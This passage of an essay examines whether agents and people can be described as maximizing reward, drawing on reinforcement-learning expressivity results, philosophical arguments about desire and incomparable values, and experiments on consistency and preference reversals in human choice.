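These theorems are about goals, and people may pursue their goals badly. Bowling and colleagues therefore deny that the well-known inconsistencies in human choice refute the reward hypothesis. Their reply is fair, but it means that choice experiments can test only the stronger claim that people behave as if they had such goals.

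### Two meals that must match

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found very simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a variation on their main example, an agent has lunch and then dinner, regardless of its actions. At each meal it chooses pizza (action 0) or soup (action 1). Its task is to eat the same thing at both meals, so the acceptable policies are (0,0), always pizza, and (1,1), always soup.

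If rewards attach to states and actions, the return of the policy that takes action a at lunch and b at dinner is

V(a,b) = r(lunch, a) + r(dinner, b).

Adding up the two matching policies gives

V(0,0) + V(1,1) = r(lunch, 0) + r(dinner, 0) + r(lunch, 1) + r(dinner, 1).

The two mismatched policies use the same four rewards, so

V(0,0) + V(1,1) = V(0,1) + V(1,0).

If both matching policies were better than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger. It never is, so no reward makes exactly the two matching policies best. For example, a reward of 1 for each pizza gives a return of 2 for always pizza, 1 for each mismatched policy and 0 for always soup, even though always soup should be as good as always pizza. Discounting or repeating the meals doesn't help, because the agent's choices don't affect how often it has lunch or dinner.

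In the original example, the agent must take a different action in each state. Abel and colleagues prove that no change to the discount factor or to which states the actions lead to would make that task expressible. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. A reward can easily make any one of these policies the best, as it did for the spinning agent. The difficulty is accepting several quite different policies while rejecting mixtures of them.

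The matching task violates the fifth axiom. The better dinner is whichever dish, pizza or soup, was eaten at lunch. Changing the lunch therefore reverses the ranking of the dinners, which no discount can do.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each set, an algorithm either found a suitable reward function or showed that none existed. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble the goals of people or animals, so these shares are weak evidence about those goals.

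Abel and colleagues also prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, even though no single reward expresses them in all of those environments. A reward that describes behaviour in one setting may therefore fail to predict it in another.

### Goals that violate the axioms

If an agent is indifferent between two goods, adding a small bonus to one should make the agent prefer it. An agent that cannot compare the goods neither prefers one nor is indifferent, which violates completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that if we accept the reward hypothesis, we can only express goals that don't involve incomparable goods. Happiness and justice are possible examples of such goods, although philosophers disagree about whether any goods are truly incomparable. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers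 keep using rewards but learn what rewards leave out, and stay open to other ways of describing goals. On the revealed preference view, completeness is automatic, so the objection has little force against the as-if claim.

Groups can violate transitivity even when none of their members do. Suppose one person ranks pizza above soup above salad, a second ranks soup above salad above pizza, and a third ranks salad above pizza above soup. Two out of three then prefer pizza to soup, soup to salad, and salad to pizza. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that no scalar reward can fit a cycle like this, because the differences in reward around the cycle must add up to zero. So when developers try to fit one reward to many people's judgments, there may be no reward that fits.

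Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate independence. An animal might want as much food as possible, provided that its expected water balance isn't negative. Plan A brings 10 units of food and −1 of water, and plan B brings 4 of food and 0 of water. The animal prefers B because A breaks the constraint. Plan C brings no food and 1 unit of water. A coin toss between A and C has an expected 5 units of food and 0 of water, which meets the constraint. The animal prefers it to a coin toss between B and C, which has an expected 2 units of food, so mixing A and B each with C reverses the preference.

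*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives set minimum requirements of this kind, and so can't be expressed by any single reward. The argument depends on applying the requirement to the average. But an animal that follows the coin toss runs short of water half the time, and when it does, an adequate average doesn't help it. If the requirement applies to each history separately, we can give every history with too little water a low utility, and the preferences satisfy all four axioms.

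Whether an agent violates independence can also depend on which lotteries the axiom covers. Many learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards acting unpredictably. An agent with this bonus may value pizza and soup equally yet prefer to toss a coin between them, which independence normally forbids. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying the axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomizing. This restriction is reasonable if the defender adopts it in advance.

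### Adding memory

The matching task becomes easy if the state at dinner includes what the agent ate for lunch. The trainer can then give a reward of 1 for a dinner that matches lunch, so both matching policies earn 1 and both mismatched ones earn 0. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with resolving the original example by constructing a richer state.

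Memory also helps a reward function express attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent that prefers a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Such an agent could be maximizing the expected square root of its return, which is about 2.2 for the safe option and 1.7 for the gamble. A Markov reward on the original states can't express this goal, because the amount another unit adds to the square root depends on how many units the agent already has. Silver and colleagues nonetheless say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Both claims are right if Silver and colleagues' state may include a running total of rewards. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add such a total,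 which they call a stock, and can then handle goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

The more memory the defender adds to the state, the harder the description is to test. If only lunch matters, we can give the agent soup for lunch and predict that it will choose soup for dinner. A record of 20 yes-or-no events distinguishes about a million pasts, and we would have to know the reward in each of them. If the state includes the entire history, no state occurs twice within one life, and the description is as empty as it was for the spinning agent.

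*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It gives axioms for preferences that depend on the past through a summary, which the agent updates at each step. One axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that if two plans begin with the same step, and the first will be at least as good as the second whatever happens next, then the first must be at least as good now. An agent that broke this rule would refute the description, provided the description's defender had already specified the summary.

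### Using several rewards

The other common reply is to give the agent more than one reward. Two rewards can express the matching task without any memory. The first gives +1 for pizza at lunch and −1 for pizza at dinner, and the second does the reverse. A policy is acceptable if neither total is negative. Always pizza and always soup both score 0 on each reward, while a policy that picks pizza for one meal and soup for the other scores −1 on one of them. The solution is imperfect because an agent that tosses a separate coin at each meal also has an expected score of 0 on both rewards, though its meals match only half the time.

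A weighted sum of two rewards can often replace them both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only when a weighted sum of them would do. It cannot replace them if, for example, the agent tries to make the smallest of its reward totals as large as possible. If the rewards are for food and water, an agent that has had plenty of food and little water should then drink, and one with the opposite past should eat, even if they are now in the same state.

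Several rewards are also necessary when one concern takes absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies even the smallest chance of it. If that outcome is poisoning, with a reward of −1,000, and pizza has a reward of 1, the agent would accept a one in 10,000 chance of poisoning to get a pizza, since the expected loss is only 0.1. A larger penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. Refusing any such risk violates continuity, which requires some gamble between pizza and poisoning to be exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them, such as soup.

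If we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, an older theorem by Melvin Hausner shows that the agent maximizes an ordered list of utilities. The agent compares options on the first utility and looks at the next only to break a tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of decisions. Their extension still assumes completeness, so it doesn't cover incomparable goods.

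*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) surveys about a dozen such ways of representing goals, and classes constraints, ordered priorities and sensitivity to risk as more expressive than Markov reward. A representation that fits more goals also rules out less behaviour. An ordered list of priorities can still be tested if its defender fixes the order beforehand. For example, if the list puts safety first, it is false of an agent that knowingly accepts a one in a billion chance of poisoning for a better pizza.

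## Philosophical arguments about what people want

Even if some reward function could express all of a person's goals, the person might not be trying to get reward. Philosophers have mostly debated an older version of the claim that people pursue reward. This version, psychological hedonism, holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. Pleasure is not the same as reward, but both views hold that people ultimately seek something internal, and want pizza, friends or justice only as a means to it.

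### Butler's argument about pleasure

The best-known argument against psychological hedonism comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler argues that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure therefore depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. He concludes that people have particular desires, such as for food, honour, revenge or another person's good, as well as a general desire for their own happiness, which he calls self-love. In his view, people who had only self-love could never be happy, because happiness consists in satisfying the particular desires.

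Butler's argument is a good reply to anyone who reasons that, since we usually enjoy getting what we want, enjoyment must be what we wanted. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, argues that blocking this inference is the argument's main value. Suppose someone enjoys helping a neighbour because they wanted the neighbour to be well. That desire explains the pleasure, whatever the reason for the desire, so the pleasure is no evidence that they helped for the sake of pleasure.

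But the argument doesn't refute hedonism itself. As Sober (1992) objected, Butler's premises are about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. A hedonist can agree that people desire food, and even that they wouldn't enjoy it if they didn't desire it, but add that they desire it only because they expect to enjoy it. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to rule this out by arguing that we can't expect pleasure from a kind deed until we want to do it. Tilley replies that we might expect it because a trusted friend told us so, or because similar deeds have pleased us before.

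A hedonist can also say that past pleasure created the desire. For example, a child tastes pizza for the first time, enjoys it, and wants pizza from then on. Butler's argument leaves room for this, since some pleasures, like that of a cool breeze, need no earlier desire. But the hedonist's reply, much like the training claim, is about how the desire arose. The child may now want pizza for its own sake. To defend the motive claim, the hedonist must show that the desire still aims at pleasure.

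### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains while feeling as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they connect for life and forget they have done so. The choice resembles the one between pizza and the button press because it separates the thing itself from the internal result it usually produces. People who wanted only good experiences should connect. Nozick thought most of us would refuse because we want to actually do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

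Most people do refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version of the thought experiment to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84 percent) preferred reality. But some of their reasons had little to do with valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who chose reality rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Some also mentioned their responsibilities to others, although Nozick had asked readers to set these aside.

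Felipe De Brigard suspected that people stuck with the life they already had because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. To test this, he reversed the story in a study published in 2010. Undergraduates imagined learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and chose whether to disconnect. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13 percent when they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

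Each version had only 24 respondents, as Weijers (2018) notes in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the difference between 54 and 50 percent is a single student. The larger gap between these results and the 84 percent for Nozick's version suggests that attachment to the status quo matters, although the two studies used different students. But it can't be the whole explanation, because then a large majority should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the life outside, and slightly less than half did.

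De Brigard's explanation is also awkward for hedonists. Half the students turned down Monaco, where their lives would presumably have been more pleasant. If they refused because they were attached to their present life, they weren't maximizing pleasure either. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence. A hedonist could reply that attachment and risk aversion both lead people to make mistakes in pursuing pleasure, but would then need to predict when people will make them.

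To reduce status quo bias, Weijers asked 77 students about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. About 55 percent of the students said life in the machine would be best for Boris, roughly 40 percentage points more than chose the machine in Nozick's version. Weijers later attributed about 12 of those points to removing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the remaining 16 to reducing other distractions in the story.

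The 55 percent may have thought that contact with reality matters but that pleasure matters more, so their answers don't show that they cared only about experience. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made Boris equally happy in both lives, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality for him. The survey had no option for indifference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a severe flaw. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two lives, and that only one of the 73 expressed indifference when explaining their choice. This is a reasonable defence, but the result shows only that most people give reality some weight, because even a very slight preference for it would decide a choice between equally happy lives.

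The Boris surveys also ask what would be good for someone else, which may differ from what the respondents want. In 2018, Weijers went back to asking people what would be best for themselves. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42 percent said they should accept a permanent place in a machine that made life "vastly more enjoyable". In a second version, all of the respondent's family and friends had already entered their own machines, and 68 percent of 101 people said they should accept. Weijers suggests that attachment to other people may explain much of what looks like status quo bias. A hedonist would also expect this shift, because the second version makes reality lonelier. The 58 percent who refused in the first version are a bigger problem for hedonism.

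Matthew Silverstein has defended hedonism by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. If this is only a claim about how our desires formed, we could still now want something other than pleasure. If it means that people who refuse the experience machine are still pursuing pleasure, then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it relies on an unconscious desire for which we have no evidence. It is more plausible that some people refuse partly to avoid the immediate discomfort they feel at the thought of connecting.

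### Schroeder's theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) defends a much closer link between desire and reward. When people want something, they usually act to get it, feel pleased if it happens, and learn from the result. Schroeder argues that the connection with learning is the essence of desire, and that action and pleasure are typical effects of desire. Most philosophers have instead treated the tendency to act as the essence. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to represent it as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that it has happened tends to produce the signal that drives reinforcement learning in the brain. He identifies this signal with the release of dopamine.

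Schroeder uses "reward" to mean the desired outcome, not a number. In reinforcement learning terms, a person's desires are roughly their brain's reward function, because they determine which outcomes produce the reward signal. Suppose a mother wants her son to pass an exam. Because she wants this, her brain produces the signal when she hears that he has passed, and the signal strengthens whatever she was doing that seemed to help.

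However, she wants her son to pass, and a drug that produced the same signal while he failed would not give her that. Similarly, most beliefs are not about neurons, even though a belief may consist of activity in neurons. In Schroeder's theory, reward is therefore part of what desiring is, but it is not generally what people desire. Somebody could desire the signal itself, but this would be one unusual desire among many. The theory also allows for parents who care what happens to their children after their own deaths, since the thought of the children doing well can produce the signal now.

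Critics object that desire seems possible without learning. Imagine that a brain injury permanently stops the mother from producing the signal, but she still drives her son to his exams and cries when he fails. It's natural to say she still wants him to pass, but Schroeder's theory implies she doesn't. A defender can reply that this case is unrealistic, because losing the dopamine system severely impairs people's ability to act. This is a good reply about human brains, but it's less convincing about desire in general. If a trainer switches off an artificial agent's learning, the agent may still cross a room, open a door and move a chair to reach a pizza. Whether or not we call this desire, the agent's behaviour no longer depends on a signal that strengthens anything.

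### Options that a single number can't rank

People who don't pursue pleasure or reward might still be maximizing something if they can rank all their options on one scale. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that they often can't. In one of Raz's examples, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. Raz also thought that refusing to make some comparisons is part of valuing certain things. Someone who would put a price on a friendship, for instance, may not understand what friendship is.

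Ruth Chang has developed what philosophers call the small-improvement argument for the claim that such options are not equally good. Suppose a graduate who is choosing between Raz's two careers makes three judgments:

- Neither career is better than the other.
- The legal career would be better with an extra $1,000 a year.
- Even with the extra $1,000, the legal career would not be better than the musical one.

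If the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The better-paid legal career would then be better than the musical career, which contradicts the third judgment. So the careers are not equally good, although neither is better. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to assign both careers the same number if neither is better. If that number is 10 and the extra money adds 0.1, the better-paid legal career gets 10.1 and ranks above the musical career.

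Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". One of her arguments begins with Mozart and a terrible painter. Mozart is clearly the more creative, so we can compare them. She then imagines a series of slightly better painters that ends with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that any one small improvement could make the comparison impossible, so she concludes that we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. A single scale can't represent parity, so Chang's view causes the same difficulty for utility functions as Raz's.

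A maximizer can reply that the graduate doesn't know which career is better. If the musical career is worth 12 and the legal one 10, an extra 0.1 doesn't change which is better, and the graduate is right to remain unsure. This is plausible for careers, which are hard to predict, but less plausible for another of Chang's examples, in which someone tastes coffee and tea and judges neither to taste better, even after a slight improvement to the coffee. The taster doesn't seem to be missing any information. John Broome has suggested that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer about which option is better. He may be right, but then the person's values don't determine a precise number for each option.

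Economists can also point out that the graduate will eventually choose, and that on the revealed preference view, choosing an option counts as preferring it. But repeated choices can count against a utility model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses Boltzmann rationality, the model of human choice that AI researchers most often use. In this model, people are more likely to choose options with higher expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues applied the same formula to the mouse and its cheese. Suppose a café customer chooses coffee and tea equally often, so the model must give them the same utility. If the café offers a five-cent discount on coffee, the customer picks discounted coffee over identical full-price coffee 99 percent of the time. The model's predictions depend only on differences in utility, and tea has the same utility as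 full-price coffee. The model therefore predicts that the customer will also pick discounted coffee over tea 99 percent of the time, but a five-cent discount is unlikely to change a real customer's choices that much.

The random-utility models that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as an alternative can avoid this false prediction. In these models, people maximize utilities that vary randomly from one choice to the next. If the customer's taste for coffee varies, the change affects both coffees equally, so the customer always prefers the discounted coffee to the full-price one but still chooses coffee and tea about equally often. The customer maximizes utility on every occasion, but no single ranking of the drinks holds all week.

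Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that assuming people maximize has been "wildly successful" in economics, but they recommend that researchers consider representations that leave some options unranked, such as a list of numbers for each option. We could score the legal career 8 for income and 2 for music, and the musical career 3 for income and 9 for music. If we call one option better only when it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something, a raise improves the legal career without making it better than the musical one. This model predicts less than a utility function, because it leaves open which career the graduate will choose. But if the graduate's values don't rank the careers, a model that derived a ranking from those values would be wrong.

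Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, instead of looking up a ranking they already have. The graduate might have to decide how much income should count against music, and could decide differently in another context. A reward function inferred from one such decision may therefore predict the next one poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think inferring rewards from people's choices is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

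Defenders of maximization can adopt a weaker definition. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats. The graduate can't do the first, because the careers are unranked, but can do the second by choosing either the musical career or the better-paid legal one. This is still a form of maximization, but without the single number that reward provides.

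### Intentions that settle a question

Unranked options seem to expose people to a version of the money pump. Say the graduate has an offer of the better-paid legal career, swaps it for the musical one, and later swaps that for the ordinary legal one. Each swap seems acceptable because the new career is no worse than the one given up, but the graduate ends up with the original career at $1,000 a year less.

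Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) suggests how people avoid this. Bratman argues that an intention is more than a strong desire combined with beliefs about how to satisfy it. Once people form an intention, they treat the decision as settled unless something important changes. After deciding on music, the graduate stops comparing careers, looks for a teacher, and turns down a law firm's interview that clashes with an audition. A hand injury would be a reason to reconsider, but the continuing appeal of law would not. The graduate therefore never makes the second swap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on arguments that agents without a complete ranking can avoid exploitation, and conclude that rationality doesn't require maximizing a single utility function.

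Bratman's account challenges maximization even when people can rank their options. In the simplest version of maximization, an agent compares its options at every moment and switches whenever another has a higher expected utility. Someone with a settled intention usually doesn't make this comparison, so they may miss a better option.

A defender of maximization can reply that sticking to plans brings better results. Deliberation takes time, and people who constantly reopen their decisions finish little and are hard to cooperate with. Bratman accepts much of this, and defends habits of not reconsidering partly because they are useful to people with limited time and attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour "resource-rational" models for similar reasons. These models assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, without assuming that they always find the best option.

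This reply is reasonable, and researchers can test it if they specify beforehand how much time and effort deliberation takes. If the reply is right, people should reconsider a decision more readily when the stakes rise or when the alternatives become easier to check. But even a successful prediction would support only the claim that people act as if they maximize reward, since a person can benefit from keeping an intention without keeping it for that reason.

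## Experiments on human choice

People's choices can be evidence against reward maximization if the experimenter fixes the options and limits the form of the reward beforehand. Economists usually test the weakest version of the hypothesis, in which people may want anything as long as their preferences are consistent. Psychologists have also tested stronger versions, in which people maximize something specific, such as their total payoff or their own comfort.

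### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B. If the same shopper also reveals a preference for B over C, the two purchases together rank A above C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that a shopper whose purchases rank A above C, through a chain of any length, never buy C when A would have cost strictly less. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases obeys GARP if and only if all of them fit a single continuous utility function in which more of any good is better.

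A smaller version of the earlier pizza and soup example violates the axiom. When pizza costs $1 and soup costs $2, a shopper spends $5 on one pizza and two soups, though two pizzas and one soup would have cost $4. The prices then swap, and the shopper spends $5 on two pizzas and one soup, though one pizza and two soups would have cost $4. Each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and had a dollar left for more food, so the two choices are inconsistent.

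Afriat's theorem also provides a way to check longer lists of purchases. We look for a utility u_i for each purchase i, and a positive number λ_i for the value of an extra dollar at that purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i × (cost of bundle j at the prices of purchase i − amount spent on purchase i).

If such numbers exist, we can construct a utility function from them. In the example, the bundle not chosen costs a dollar less each time, so we need u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

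One inconsistent choice is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure how severe the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which is found by shrinking every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. If we treat each $5 budget as $4, the contradiction disappears because the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper than the budget. The shopper therefore scores 4/5, or 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent, and may be wasting up to 20 percent of the money.

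### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large test of this kind with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts at randomly chosen prices. Only one account would pay out, with even odds for each, and at the end a computer picked one round to pay for real. A cautious participant could hold equal amounts in both accounts and a bolder one could put everything in the cheaper account, and both would pass the test if their choices were consistent.

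Participants scored 0.881 on average, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. Every simulated participant broke GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck, but about 23 percent of the real participants never broke it. Forty-five percent of the real participants scored above 0.95, a common threshold that Choi and colleagues call purely subjective. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920, and those 65 or older averaged 0.843. Among households with similar incomes, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth.

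These results support the as-if claim fairly well. Most people came much closer to maximizing some utility function than random choosers did, although most also departed from it. But a high score doesn't mean that someone was good at pursuing money. A participant who always put every point in the first account would be perfectly consistent, even though this often means buying the more expensive account when both are equally likely to pay.

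Consistency in an experiment is also a poor predictor of consistency elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares 1,055 people's choices in a budget experiment with their supermarket purchases, and finds no correlation between the two consistency scores. Purchase records very commonly violate GARP, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), but the records are hard to interpret. A shopper's tastes may change between visits, and, as Choi and colleagues point out, ordinary changes in prices and income often create no opportunity for inconsistent choices.

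### Do people prefer in circles?

With only two goods, any set of purchases that breaks GARP must contain a direct contradiction between two purchases. Experiments with two accounts therefore can't find people whose preferences conflict only when we compare three or more options. In 1969, Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to find such people. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the bigger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the safer one. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and selected the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern. Each then made every comparison 20 times, and he concluded that several had intransitive preferences.

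People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so their choices can look circular overall even when their preferences are transitive on each occasion. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic choosing where to meet a student. The academic prefers the alumni centre to the library two thirds of the time, the library to the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre two thirds of the time. The academic teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer meeting place, so the ranking is transitive on any given day.

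Varying preferences of this kind still rule out some patterns. If someone's ranking is transitive on every occasion, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For the academic, the left side is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓, which is exactly 1. Suppose a colleague chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. If these choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, at least 80 percent of the mixture must rank A over B and B over C, so the colleague should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. If the colleague does so only 70 percent of the time, no such mixture can explain the choices.

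When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants violated it to a statistically significant degree. They repeated the experiment with 18 new, unscreened participants and again found only one who did. That person also violated the test with a second set of money gambles, but nobody violated it with gambles for prizes such as coffee and film rentals. In simulations, the test detected about 77 percent of a wide range of violations, so it would probably have detected common and pronounced intransitivity.

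Tversky's results are therefore weak evidence against maximization, but the reanalysis doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. It allows each person any number of rankings, in any proportions, so a person can pass its test without having one stable ranking. Some economists have since combined choices with response times, and argue that people show a substantial amount of intransitivity that no noise could explain.

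### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversals are a more serious problem. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One pair was:

- a safer bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

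Participants first chose between a safer and a riskier bet in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Overall, participants asked more for the riskier bet after about 83 percent of choices of the safer one, but asked more for the safer bet after only about 6 percent of choices of the riskier one.

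The students were only imagining the bets, so they might not have thought very hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third experiment in which 14 participants played for money after lengthy instructions. The reversal rate was still about 56 percent. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott had designed to discredit the psychologists' work. They controlled for weak incentives, confusion and several other explanations. People who had chosen the safer bet reversed 56 percent of the time without monetary incentives and 70 percent with them.

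Randomness doesn't explain most of these reversals either. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked 184 people about two bets, an 80 percent chance of £12 and a 25 percent chance of £50. They measured each bet's value in two ways. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between the bet and various sums of money, and the value was the sum they chose about as often as the bet. In the second, participants stated a value directly. Only 13 people reversed their preferences under the first method, but 118 did under the second, and 117 of those chose the safer bet while valuing the riskier one more highly.

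In a study by Loomes and Pogrebna, 85 people typically valued the riskier of two bets at more than £12, yet chose the safer bet on all eight occasions, even though it could pay no more than £12. The average stated value of the riskier bet was £18.32, compared with £6.55 when the researchers inferred it from choices.

People were quite consistent within each task. For example, those who put a high price on one risky bet tended to put a high price on another. This suggests that people use one procedure to choose and another to set prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the chance of losing. We can fit a utility function to each task, but no single function fits both. We therefore can't use a person's choices to predict the prices they will name, as we should be able to if they had one stable ranking.

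### The matching law

In the experiments so far, people could want anything. Richard Herrnstein's work tests the stronger claim that people and animals maximize their total payoff. In 1961, he published an experiment in which pigeons could peck two keys. Each key made food available at unpredictable times, and the food then waited for the next peck. Herrnstein found that the pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to the food they had received:

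B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks at each key, and R₁ and R₂ are the amounts of food from each. If one key supplied two thirds of the food, it received about two thirds of the pecks. This is the matching law.

In that experiment, matching also earned the pigeons close to the maximum amount of food, because it was worth visiting the poorer key now and then to collect the food waiting there. In 1979, Herrnstein and Gene Heyman distinguished matching from maximizing by making food depend on time at one key and on the number of pecks at the other. The pigeons could have earned the most food by spending nearly all their time at the second key, with brief visits to the first. Instead, they came close to matching and got less food.

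Herrnstein explained matching by a process he called melioration, in which an animal shifts towards whichever option has recently paid more per unit of effort or time. In a study published in 1993, he and his colleagues tested people with games in which this leads to a poor total. Suppose x is the fraction of a player's last ten choices that were A, and the payoffs are

A: 13 − 8x points

B: 10 − 8x points.

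In one game, option A always pays 3 points more than option B. But choosing A instead of B also lowers the payoff of each of the next ten choices by 0.8 points, or 8 points in total. A player who always chooses A eventually gets 5 points per choice, while one who always chooses B gets 10. Many participants in games like this moved towards the option with the higher immediate payoff, so they were clearly responding to reward but not maximizing their return.

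However, nobody had told the participants how the payoffs worked. Todd Gureckis and Bradley Love showed in 2009 that people did better when the screen gave them cues about how their past choices had changed the state of the game. In 2013, Chris Sims and colleagues argued that melioration can be the best strategy for a learner who doesn't know that past choices affect later payoffs, because most simple explanations of the evidence favour the option with the higher immediate payoff. This is a good defence of the participants' rationality. It also makes the maximizing account more testable, because it predicts that melioration will decline as people learn the rule. But predicting what people will do before they learn the rule requires knowing how they learn as well as what the payoffs are.

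### Helping when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson tested another specific motive, relieving one's own distress. If people help others only for this reason, they should help less when they can easily walk away.

In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students watched a woman called Elaine, who was an actress on videotape, appear to receive electric shocks. Half of the students could leave after two of ten rounds, and the other half had to watch all ten. Batson also led half of each group to believe that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own, to increase their concern for her. The experimenter then asked the students whether they would take Elaine's place.

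| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% helped | 82% helped |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved much as the hedonist would predict, since most helped only when they would otherwise have to watch. But an easy escape didn't reduce helping among those who thought she was like them. With only 11 students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 2 and 10 out of 11 is large.

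Hedonists have proposed several other rewards that could explain this:

- *Escape from memories.* The students may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by leading people to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt concern still helped.
- *Avoiding guilt.* People who feel concern may expect to feel worse about themselves if they refuse. Batson gave some participants a good excuse by telling them that most others had declined, and those who felt the most concern usually helped anyway.
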